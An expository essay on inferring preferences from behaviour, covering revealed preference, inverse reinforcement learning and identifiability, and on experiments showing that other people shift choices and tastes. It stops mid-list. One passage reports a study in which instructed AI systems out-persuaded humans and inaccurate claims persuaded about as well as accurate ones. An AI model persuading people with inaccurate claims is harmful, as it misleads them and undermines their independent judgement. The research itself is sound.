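# Learning human preferences from behaviour when other people change them

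## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases and prices, and psychologists and biologists infer them from the behaviour of people and animals. Computer scientists do it to build systems that can act on someone's behalf without a full written statement of that person's wishes. In this field, a preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes, while a choice is the act an observer can record. Every method therefore needs some assumption about how rankings lead to choices. Most methods also assume that the ranking stays the same throughout the observations.

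Suppose a software assistant records the restaurant a woman books each Friday to suggest places she will like. Over ten weeks she books a Thai restaurant eight times and an Italian one twice. Then she makes a new friend, and over the next ten weeks the counts reverse. Her taste may have changed, she may be deferring to the friend, or the friend may have told her that the Italian place has a better chef. The bookings look the same in each case, but the best suggestion for a Friday when she eats alone could differ. The general question is how much an observer can learn about what a person wants while other people, and perhaps the observer, are changing it.

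### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and leave mental states out of economics. He wanted to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). The method that grew out of this proposal, revealed preference, infers a person's ranking from her choices. If she picks X when she could have had Y, she ranks X at least as high as Y. Economists kept the method but, according to the encyclopedia, largely did not adopt Samuelson's definition. Under that definition, preferences are only patterns in choices, so in the restaurant case there is nothing behind the bookings for the friend to have changed or left alone. If preferences are instead states of mind, the bookings are evidence of them and can mislead.

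On either view, a person's choices must be consistent before we can infer a ranking from them. The usual minimum requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X when both are available. Someone who picks Thai from a list of Thai and Italian, and then picks Italian from a list of Thai, Italian and Mexican, breaks the axiom, because a third option should not reverse her ranking of the other two.

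People make choices that seem inconsistent, sometimes for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines dessert when the only fruit left is one apple, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. Her choices are inconsistent only if the observer describes the options as "apple" and "nothing", which leaves out her wish not to take the last piece.

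When the observed choices are purchases, prices also matter, and a change in what someone buys need not break any axiom. Suppose a curry costs 10 and a pizza costs 20, and a customer spends 60 in a month on four curries and one pizza. The next month the prices swap, and she buys one curry and four pizzas, again spending 60. In each month the other basket would have cost 90, more than she spent, so a single fixed ranking can account for both months. Suppose instead that she buys mostly curry when curry is expensive and mostly pizza when pizza is expensive. Each month she then spends 90 when the other basket would have cost 60, and no single ranking on which more food is better can account for that. Afriat's theorem, from which Demuynck and Hjertstrand start their survey of the revealed preference literature, generalises this test. A finite set of prices and purchases is compatible with one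 utility function (a rule that gives each basket a number, higher for better) exactly when it contains no contradiction of this sort, either directly between two baskets or through a chain of several.

The test relies on the assumption of stable preferences when it compares one month with another. Alston and Chalfant's review *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, named after the generalised form of the axiom, therefore describes such tests as checks on whether data are consistent with stable preferences. A failure is hard to interpret. The customer may have been confused, or she may have had one orderly ranking in March and a different one in April, which is not irrational. A pass does not prove stability either. In the first version of the example, her tastes could have moved towards pizza between the two months, and the price change would have hidden it.

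Some economists study choices that no single stable ranking can explain. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2014), in *Prices versus Preferences*, looked for the smallest variation in tastes that would make a set of observed choices consistent, and used it to examine how much of the fall in tobacco consumption came from rising prices. Others assume that a person's choices come from a probability distribution over rankings. This allows choices to vary from day to day, but it still relies on an assumption of stability. *Price Heterogeneity* (2022) points out that the standard random utility model follows when the distribution is stable across observations.

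### States, actions and rewards

Restaurant bookings usually depend on one another. A person may eat cheaply on Thursday to afford a good dinner on Saturday, and an observer who assumes that Thursday's meal simply reflects her taste will misjudge her preferences. Computer scientists model such sequences of choices with a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines in the standard way.

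A state describes the situation at one moment, for example the day of the week, the money left in the account and who is coming to dinner. An action is something the person can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state.

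The worth of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, three dinners in a row that each bring a reward of 10 are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. Most models of choice use Q(s, a), the discounted total a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The cheap Thursday meal can have a low reward but a high Q, because Q includes the reward it leads to on Saturday.

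In this standard form, neither R nor the policy depends on time, so the same situation brings the same reward in week 2 and in week 20. The strength of this assumption depends on what the analyst includes in the state. If the state records whether the friend is present, one fixed reward function can favour Italian food with the friend and Thai food without. Otherwise, the same function has to account for two sets of bookings that suggest opposite preferences.

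### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching machines skills from demonstrations and for finding out what a natural system is trying to achieve.

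Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat inferring preferences from behaviour as a problem in Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a record of the states a person was in and the actions she took there. In the simplest version, the analyst already knows how the environment works and how heavily the person discounts the future. The analyst also needs a prior, which is how plausible each possible reward function is before anyone looks at the record, and a model of choice, which gives the probability of each action under any candidate reward function. The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior, so that a reward function gains credibility in proportion to the probability it gives to the recorded actions. In practice, a computer draws candidate reward functions at random, works out the behaviour that would follow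 from each, and keeps candidates more often the better they match the record.

The last step is to use the inferred rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis computed new policies from them and found that these served the observed agent's own preferences significantly better than the agent's own behaviour had. This is possible because the model of choice allows for mistakes, so the analyst does not have to copy them. Rewards are also easier to reuse than habits. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a succinct form of an agent's preferences that an analyst can transfer to another agent, and that stays useful when the new problem differs mildly from the old one. In a city with different restaurants, knowing that she likes hot food and hates queues is more helpful than a record of her Friday bookings.

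Not every use needs the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. That may be enough for teaching a machine to drive. But according to Skalse and Abate, when the aim is to understand a person's preferences, the inferred reward has to match what the person really wants as closely as possible.

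### Models of choice

The simplest model of choice is that the person always takes the best action. Real people make mistakes and have limited information, so most work allows for some noise. In Boltzmann choice the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in that state. The positive number β sets how closely choices follow values. Take three restaurants with values 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1 the formula gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. With β at 3 the best restaurant gets 95%, and with β close to 0 the three are almost equally likely.

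A related model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. Skalse and Abate give an example where this is plausible. A traveller can take a direct train, or a slightly faster route with several changes on which one missed connection causes a long delay. Someone who knows that she makes mistakes may well take the direct train, although a flawless planner would not. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

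The bookings from the start of the section illustrate the procedure. Suppose the analyst considers only two reward functions, one that gives Thai 2 and Italian 1, and one with the numbers swapped, and finds them equally plausible at first. The analyst also treats each Friday as a separate choice and sets β to 1. A Thai booking then has a probability of 73% under the first reward function and 27% under the second. Each Thai booking therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7, and each Italian booking divides them by the same amount. After ten weeks, with eight Thai bookings and two Italian, the odds are about 400 to 1 that she prefers Thai.

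After twenty weeks the odds are even again, because the second ten weeks exactly cancel the first. An analyst who fits the size of the gap, instead of choosing between two candidates, will conclude that she has no preference, which is wrong for both halves of the record. The calculation multiplies one probability per Friday, all from the same reward function, so the order of the Fridays does not affect the answer. Shuffling the twenty bookings at random would give the same result, although the shuffled record would be much better evidence of indifference. The information about the friend's arrival was in the order, which the analysis ignored by assuming a stable reward.

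Much preference data comes as comparisons between two things, and the standard tool for those is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a positive strength w, and sets the probability that a person picks i over j at

P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If w is the exponential of a reward, this is Boltzmann choice between two options with β at 1. Developers of language models fit the same formula to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If Thai food has strength 9 for her, Italian 3 and Mexican 1, she picks Thai over Italian 75% of the time and Italian over Mexican 75% of the time. The model also predicts, without a direct comparison, that she picks Thai over Mexican 90% of the time. Such predictions make the model useful, but they depend on stable preferences. If she compared Thai with Italian in spring and Italian with Mexican in autumn, the 90% figure holds only if Italian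 food had the same strength for her on both dates.

### Why a stable reward is still ambiguous

A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If two reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, no amount of data on that behaviour will distinguish them.

Ng and Russell saw from the outset that rewards have this problem. They worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is large. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for the case where rewards attach to states. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

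(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In the formula, P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. So the condition is that, from every state, the policy's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

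If the reward is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy. The same is true of any constant reward. A diner who gets 5 from every meal has no reason to avoid any restaurant, so her bookings could follow any pattern, including the one in the record. Observing more optimal behaviour therefore cannot rule out a constant reward.

Rescaling causes the other standing ambiguity, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change the best policy. In Amin and Singh's example, four states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with these rewards behaves exactly like an agent with the original ones in every possible environment. Amin and Singh regard this as a matter of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. That seems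 right as long as the analyst studies one person at a time and does not compare how strongly two people feel.

When choices are noisy, their frequencies give the analyst some information about how much a person prefers one option to another, as well as which one they prefer. But frequencies alone don't determine the scale of the preference. A person who picks the better of two restaurants 73% of the time could value them 1 unit apart and have a β of 1, or value them 10 units apart and have a β of 0.1, where a lower β means less careful choices. The analyst can't tell from the frequencies whether the person has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a mild one and chooses carefully.

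The more serious ambiguity comes from records that cover too few situations. Suppose the woman always books Thai when three restaurants are available. Rewards of 10 for Thai, 9 for Italian and 0 for Mexican fit her choices, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. Now the Thai restaurant stops taking bookings. She can book the Italian, or she can queue for the Thai with an even chance of a table, knowing that only the Mexican place will still be open if she fails. Queuing is worth 5 on average under either set of rewards, so she should book the Italian if it is worth 9 and queue if it is worth 1. An assistant that had inferred the wrong set would still have predicted all her earlier choices correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the usual models of choice, this kind of ambiguity does no harm while the learnt reward is used in the environment it came from, but that nobody can guarantee it will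 carry over to a new one. They also find that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or workings of the environment can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

When a record of behaviour is narrow, many rewards can fit it, and there are two broad responses. One is to add a rule for choosing among those rewards. Ng and Russell suggested taking the reward under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but it may not be the person's own reward. The other response is to collect better evidence. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set up any environment needs only a small number of them to identify a non-constant reward, up to the choice of units. If only some environments are available, always choosing the most informative one next comes close to the best possible result.

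That remedy depends on a stable reward more than any earlier approach does. Amin and Singh's experimenter assumes that the same unknown reward function R underlies every experiment, and so keeps only the reward functions that fit them all. Suppose Thai and Italian were the only two options, and the woman ranked Thai first in the spring experiment and Italian first in the autumn one. The spring data fit only rewards that rate Thai at least as high as Italian, and the autumn data fit only rewards that rate Italian at least as high as Thai. Only a constant reward fits both, so an analyst who trusted the method would report that she does not care where she eats. If the reward may change between dates, many more explanations fit again.

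An observer who wants to narrow down a person's reward has to watch them for longer and in more varied circumstances, which gives the person more time and more occasions to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several lines of evidence that underlying preferences do change, including successful explanations of behaviour that rely on habit, parental influence and imitation, though it notes that some authors think these preferences stay fixed and only appear to change.

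## Evidence that other people change what a person chooses and wants

The woman who switched from Thai to Italian food did so after meeting a friend, but the timing alone doesn't show that the friend caused the switch. She might have tired of Thai food anyway, or chosen a friend who already shared her new taste. Experimenters avoid both problems by deciding, usually at random, what each participant learns about other people. Many such experiments have found social influence, which is any effect of other people's choices, opinions or arguments on what a person chooses or wants.

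The experiments differ in how much they reveal about what people want. If the woman books an Italian restaurant when the friend is joining her for dinner, she may just be being polite. If she books it when she eats alone, it is more plausible that her taste has changed, and if she still does so a year after the friend has left town, the change has lasted. Few experiments have followed people for close to a year.

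### Choices that follow the crowd

In an experiment published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up an artificial music market, Music Lab, with unknown songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. As *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes, the experimenters randomly assigned each visitor in this second group to one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. The songs were the same in every world, so if one did well in one world and badly in another, the reason had to be chance or the behaviour of earlier visitors. According to *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, the experimenters argued that hits are hard for experts to predict because social influence can keep a song's popularity from matching its quality.

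A download count might change what people like, or only what they try. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from about 14,000 Music Lab users, modelling the decision to sample a song separately from the decision to download it. Social influence mattered only for sampling. On this account, the counts changed which songs people considered, known as their consideration sets, but not how they judged a song once they had heard it. This can still greatly change a record of choices, because people rarely download songs they have never heard. In the same way, a friend who keeps suggesting an Italian restaurant could double the woman's Italian bookings without changing how much she enjoys either cuisine.

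Earlier votes on a website can also influence later ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* also describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a discussion site a single false upvote, a single false downvote, or no vote. Later readers were more likely to upvote the comments given a false upvote. Comments given a false downvote attracted more downvotes, but they attracted even more upvotes, and ended up no worse than the untouched ones. Muchnik and colleagues think that any early vote drew more people into voting, and that voters generally prefer to be positive. An observer who used the final scores to measure what readers liked would therefore have overestimated how much they liked the comments given a false upvote, but would not have underestimated how much they liked those given a false downvote.

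Some choices change because other people are present. In Solomon Asch's experiments, a participant judged the length of lines after several confederates of the experimenter had given the same wrong answer. This is the standard test of conformity, which means choosing as others do for approval or to fit in, whether or not one's private view has changed. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which 59% went along with the majority at least once, and students did so more often when the majority came from their own group. The length of a line is a matter of fact, so many of these students probably gave an answer they did not believe.

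People may also adapt to an audience that has said nothing. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, Seon and Chung (2025) used a gambling task in which participants sometimes learnt that a partner would see their choice. The partner either liked risk or avoided it. Seon and Chung explain participants' observed choices by what the participants believed about the partner's preferences. An analyst who leaves the audience out of the state would mistake this adaptation for a reward function that changes from one trial to the next.

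### Private judgements

Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, tested whether people keep a changed opinion when they no longer see the group's opinion. Chinese college students rated the attractiveness of young women in 280 photographs on an 8-point scale. After each rating, they saw what was supposedly the average rating from 200 other students. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, this number matched the student's own rating a quarter of the time and was otherwise 1, 2 or 3 points higher or lower. The students rated the same faces again after 1 day, 3 days, 7 days or 3 months.

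Experiments that ask for the same rating twice can make people seem to conform when they haven't. If a student gives a face 8 out of 8, the group average she sees can only be the same or lower. Her second rating will probably be lower anyway, because extreme ratings tend to be partly accidental. The researchers controlled for this and still found that students who returned after one or three days had moved towards the group. Those who returned after seven days or three months showed no such shift.

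Huang and colleagues conclude that the students' private views had changed for a short time. This is reasonable, because a student who only wanted to fit in would have had to remember the group's rating of one face out of 280 for three days. The three-day limit is less certain, because nobody was tested between the third day and the seventh, and a small effect could have gone undetected from the seventh day on. Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, used the same kind of task with 41 children and 90 faces. Six-year-olds moved towards their peers' ratings and the shift was still there a day later, while younger children did not conform even after half an hour.

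*Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods* found a stronger effect over the same period. One group saw ratings suggesting that their peers liked healthy food, another saw ratings suggesting that their peers liked unhealthy food, and a control group saw no peer ratings. Three days later, the healthy-norm group gave unhealthy foods an average rating of 3.95, compared with 4.81 in the unhealthy-norm group and 4.60 in the control group. The difference between the two norm groups was 0.87 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. The pattern was the same for new foods. Participants had no peer ratings of these to remember, so the influence seems to have changed their attitude to a whole category of food. However, the experiment measured ratings of pictures, and people may rate a food highly but still choose a different one.

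### Learning what someone else wants

A person can also pick up a taste while working out what somebody else would choose. The best-studied case is patience. Someone who chooses between money now and a larger sum later reveals how steeply delay reduces the value of money to her. The usual model is

V = R / (1 + KD)

where R is the later sum, D is the delay and K is her discount rate. If K is 0.01 per day, £20 due in 30 days is worth £15.38 to her today. If K is 0.1, the same promise is worth only £5. Researchers often treat the discount rate as a stable personality trait. Because mild errors in the assumed rate of discounting can badly distort an inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate found, other people's influence on patience could damage an inference about something else, such as which foods a person likes.

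Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, asked 27 people to make 100 choices of this kind for themselves. Each person then chose on behalf of a partner and found out after every choice what the partner would have picked. Finally, they alternated between choosing for themselves and for the partner. Participants thought the partner was a person in the next room, but it was a computer simulation set to be much more or much less patient than they were. By the end, their own discount rates had moved towards the partner's. The average shift, estimated from the reported test statistic, was about 0.65 of the standard deviation between participants, a moderate effect.

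Two further tests narrow down the cause. Discount rates moved by a similar amount when the researchers told participants that the partner was a computer, so a wish to be accepted is unlikely to explain the result. In the other test, participants saw the same options as dots on a graph and learnt which side of an invisible line each dot fell on. They pressed the same buttons but did not have to imagine anybody's preferences, and their own discount rates did not detectably change. Garvert and colleagues infer that people have to simulate another person's preferences for their own to shift. Each test had about two dozen people, so finding no effect in the dot task is weaker evidence than the shifts in the other two tests.

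In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) repeated the procedure with 738 people aged 14 to 24. They told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, and that one of the choices they made for themselves would be paid out. The simulated partner's discount rate was about ten times higher or lower than the participant's own. The vast majority of participants shifted their discount rate towards the partner's without going past it.

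The researchers' explanation is that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat a similar person's choices as evidence about them. In their model, a person has an estimate of her own taste, measured as the logarithm of K, with uncertainty u. She also assumes that she and the partner belong to a group whose members' tastes vary by σ around an unknown average. Once she knows the partner's taste precisely, her estimate moves a fraction w of the way towards it, where

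w = u² / (u² + 2σ²)

The formula includes the 2 because she and the partner may each differ from the group's average. If a person is certain of her taste, her u is 0 and her K does not change. With u at 1.2 and σ at 1.13, which are close to the averages in the experiment, w is 0.36. If her K was 0.01 and the partner's is 0.1, hers rises to about 0.023, and the value she places on £20 in 30 days falls from £15.38 to about £11.85.

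As the model predicts, people with more uncertain tastes shifted more, with a correlation of 0.61 after allowing for σ. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the researchers estimated both u and σ from each person's whole record, including the choices made after the shift. The choices people made before they met the partner provide some independent support, because for 64% of participants, an uncertain taste explained the variation in those choices better than a fixed taste with random errors. Older participants also shifted slightly less and were slightly more certain of what they wanted.

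Participants became slightly more patient overall, whichever partner they met. Moutoussis and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that it could reflect a stigma against impatience or simply practice at the task. *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, a later paper, also reports larger shifts towards patience. Two samples of neurotypical adults shifted towards patient partners by 0.62 and 0.37 standard deviations, and towards impulsive partners by 0.31 and 0.13. The 0.13 shift was not statistically significant. The basic finding has therefore replicated, but more reliably for patient partners than for impulsive ones.

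Attitudes to risk can spread in a similar way. Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences*, found that people took more risks after observing a risk-seeking person's choices and fewer after observing a cautious person's. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, an experiment from 2026, found that this influence was also lopsided and suggested that people give extra weight to caution. It found no such bias for ambiguous gambles, in which the odds are unknown. Researchers still dispute whether observing others changes a person's attitude to risk or only makes the options those others chose more appealing. In either case, an analyst cannot assume that a patient friend and an impatient one, or a cautious friend and a reckless one, will cancel each other out.

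### Arguments and conversation

The people in these experiments heard no arguments for changing their minds. In a group discussion they would also hear reasons, whose effect is hard to separate from that of the discomfort of being outnumbered. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes several attempts to separate the two. In an early experiment by Kenneth Hardy, one man heard six confederates give their opinions on divorce and their reasons, so he received information as well as pressure. Levitan and Verhulst later removed discussion altogether and found that people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had faced a group that unanimously disagreed with them. The article's own experiment brought discussion back, on a politically charged topic in a real context, to find out how much of the change in opinion comes from information and how much from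 conformity. All three experiments measured opinions, which depend on what people believe about the world as well as on what they want.

Some of the largest recent experiments replace the group with an AI system. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed participants for two months. They measured belief, and someone who stops believing that the moon landing was staged may still want the same things as before.

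*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Participants' ratings shifted 4.7 points more than the control group's after they talked to ordinary members of the public, 6.9 points more after professional fundraisers and 8.3 points more after elite competitive debaters. AI systems shifted ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to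 34% after talking to a human.

These conversations probably did not change what people ultimately wanted. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by giving information, and groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims per conversation changed people's minds more. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. A person who hears a dozen new claims about a housing policy may come to support it because she now expects it to lower rents, which she wanted all along. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

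In a final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. These donations are better evidence than ratings because they involved real money. But the AI system was instructed to explain what donations achieve, so people may have given more either because they cared more about children in need or because they had a higher opinion of the charity.

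### Size, persistence and reversibility

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The people in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and many participants did not return, but it covers a longer period than earlier follow-ups of conversations with AI systems. The remaining 1.9-point effect also suggests that the original shift was more than politeness towards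 the researchers, since people had little reason to stay polite for months.

A single exposure to other people's views often has a moderate effect at first, but in studies that checked again weeks or months later, most of the effect had usually gone. The experiments on patience come closest to measuring wants, because they estimate how a person trades one outcome against another and some of the choices were for real money. But both Garvert and colleagues and Moutoussis and colleagues retested people within the same session, so we can't tell from their data whether the new discount rates lasted until the next day.

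Garvert and colleagues provide some evidence that these shifts can be reversed. In a second experiment, 27 people learnt one partner's preferences before a brain scan and another partner's during it. The partners' discount rates were equally far from the participant's original rate, on opposite sides. Participants moved towards the first partner and then back towards the second. The move back could have been the first partner's influence wearing off, because the second partner lay in the direction of the original rate, but the scans make that less likely. In a region at the front of the brain that responds to value, activity for the participant's own choices and for the second partner's became more alike, and people with a larger change tended to move further towards that partner (a correlation of 0.54). Participants' estimates of the first partner's preferences also moved towards the second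 partner's. They seem to have been mixing up several people's preferences, including their own, and a shift of that kind might be easy to undo.

Other effects may be harder to undo. If the friend's only influence was to get the woman to try the Italian restaurant, she will still know what the food is like after the friend has gone. That knowledge could permanently change where she books, even though her preferences stayed the same.

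Almost all of these experiments also exposed people to the views of strangers, and most did so only once, but the woman may eat with her friend every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that existing relationships can make a message unusually effective, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. If each dinner renews an influence that would otherwise fade in a few days, her bookings will look like a settled taste for as long as the friendship lasts.

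The evidence for change over years is mostly observational. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews large international surveys in which people's values differ between generations, in ways closely linked to economic security and stable institutions. It also reviews studies that follow people's personalities through adulthood. These changes are much larger and longer-lasting than any in the experiments. But people were not randomly assigned their parents, friends or decade of birth, so the surveys cannot separate the influence of other people from everything else that happened to them.

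## Why one change in behaviour fits several explanations

Outside an experiment, an observer can see when a person's choices changed but has to infer the cause. Suppose the woman who books a restaurant every Friday chooses between two places, A, which is Thai, and B, which is Italian. Before she meets her friend she picks A 73% of the time, and afterwards she picks it 27% of the time. If she follows Boltzmann choice with β at 1, only the gap between the two values matters, and the formula reduces to

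P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(A) − Q(B))))

A gap of +1 gives 73% and a gap of −1 gives 27%. The observer has to explain why the gap seems to have fallen by 2.

### Four accounts of the same reversal

In the taste account, what she enjoys has changed. She used to give a dinner at A a value of 2 and a dinner at B a value of 1, and now she gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2.

In the information account, the friend has told her that A's chef has left. She likes good cooking as much as ever, but she now expects a dinner at A to be worth 0 instead of 2. B is still worth 1, so the gap is −1.

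In the approval account, her beliefs and tastes have not changed. But the friend likes B, and pleasing the friend is worth 2 to her. This raises the value of booking B from 1 to 3, while A stays at 2.

In the attention account, none of the values has changed. The friend talks about B so much that A comes to mind on only 37% of Fridays. On those Fridays she compares the two and picks A 73% of the time, as before. On the others she books B without considering A. Since 0.37 × 0.73 = 0.27, she picks A on 27% of all Fridays.

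All four accounts agree on the probability of every booking, so even an endless record of Fridays with the friend around would fit them equally well. A mixture could fit too, with taste accounting for 1 unit of the fall, and information and approval for half a unit each. The observer can work out the total fall from the record, but not how much each cause contributed. The record does rule out carelessness alone, because a lower β moves her choices towards 50% but never past it.

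### Observations that would separate them

The accounts predict different choices on Fridays when something else changes. The table shows how often she would pick A under each account if the friend were away and would never find out where she ate, if she learnt that A's chef had not left after all, or if someone pointed A out to her just before she booked.

| Account | Friend absent | Information corrected | A pointed out |
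|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Information | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Approval | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Attention | 27% | 27% | 73% |

A partial recovery suggests that both approval and taste contributed to the fall. If each caused half of it, she would pick A 50% of the time when the friend was away.

The tests are harder to run cleanly than they look in the table. Telling her that A still has its chef also reminds her that A exists, so she could return to A even if the attention account is right. An observer can deal with this by first mentioning A without saying anything new about it. The friend's absence can be ambiguous too, because if A slips her mind only when the friend is talking about B while she books, she will remember it when the friend is away.

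A price cut is another way to test the attention account. Suppose A becomes cheap enough to add 4 to its value, but she only finds out if she thinks of A and looks it up. Under the other three accounts, the gap rises from −1 to +3, and she picks A 95% of the time. Under the attention account, she picks it only about 37% of the time, because she doesn't learn about the price cut when she doesn't think of A.

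No test in the table directly shows that her taste has changed. The observer infers that it has when the tests for the other explanations all fail to bring her back to A, but those tests can fail for other reasons. She may not believe the correction, or she may suspect that the friend will hear where she ate. Each such failure makes it look as if her taste has changed. Recording the steps that lead to a choice is safer. The Music Lab website, for example, logged which songs people sampled as well as which they downloaded.

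### What a fixed preference hides

As with the twenty bookings earlier, an analyst who fits one fixed gap g to both periods finds no preference. With 100 bookings from each period, the woman chose A 73 + 27 = 100 times out of 200, so

g = ln(100/100) = 0

But under the approval and attention accounts, she preferred A by 1 unit on all 200 Fridays. An assistant that relied on the estimate would choose at random when booking for her alone, so half the time it would send her to the restaurant she likes less.

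More data makes the analyst more certain that g is near zero, a value it never had. With 200 bookings, the usual 95% confidence interval for g runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. With 2,000 bookings divided in the same way, it runs from −0.09 to 0.09. The estimate also depends on when the observations happened to start and stop. If 150 of the 200 bookings came from before the meeting, it would be about +0.47.

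The change itself is easy to detect. A model with different gaps before and after the meeting makes the record of 200 bookings over a billion times as probable as the fixed model does. But all four accounts improve the fit by exactly this amount, so the improvement is not evidence for a change of taste in particular.

### Wants and decision procedures

All four accounts assume that she tends to choose what she values more. Without that assumption, a fifth account also fits, in which the gap stays at +1 but β changes from 1 to −1, so she picks the restaurant she values less more often after meeting the friend. This is implausible, but the bookings do not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is general.

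A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, and a planner and reward function are a possible explanation if p(R) = π. Even if the observer knows the whole policy, any reward function is compatible with it, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

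Watching someone in many different environments, as Amin and Singh propose, does not solve this problem, because their method assumes that the person acts optimally. Here the observer does not know what mistakes she makes. A helper could therefore fall far short of the best it could have achieved for her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes this shortfall at least half the largest possible.

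When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can combine them to get the policy, so a program for the two cannot be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

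- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs the policy.
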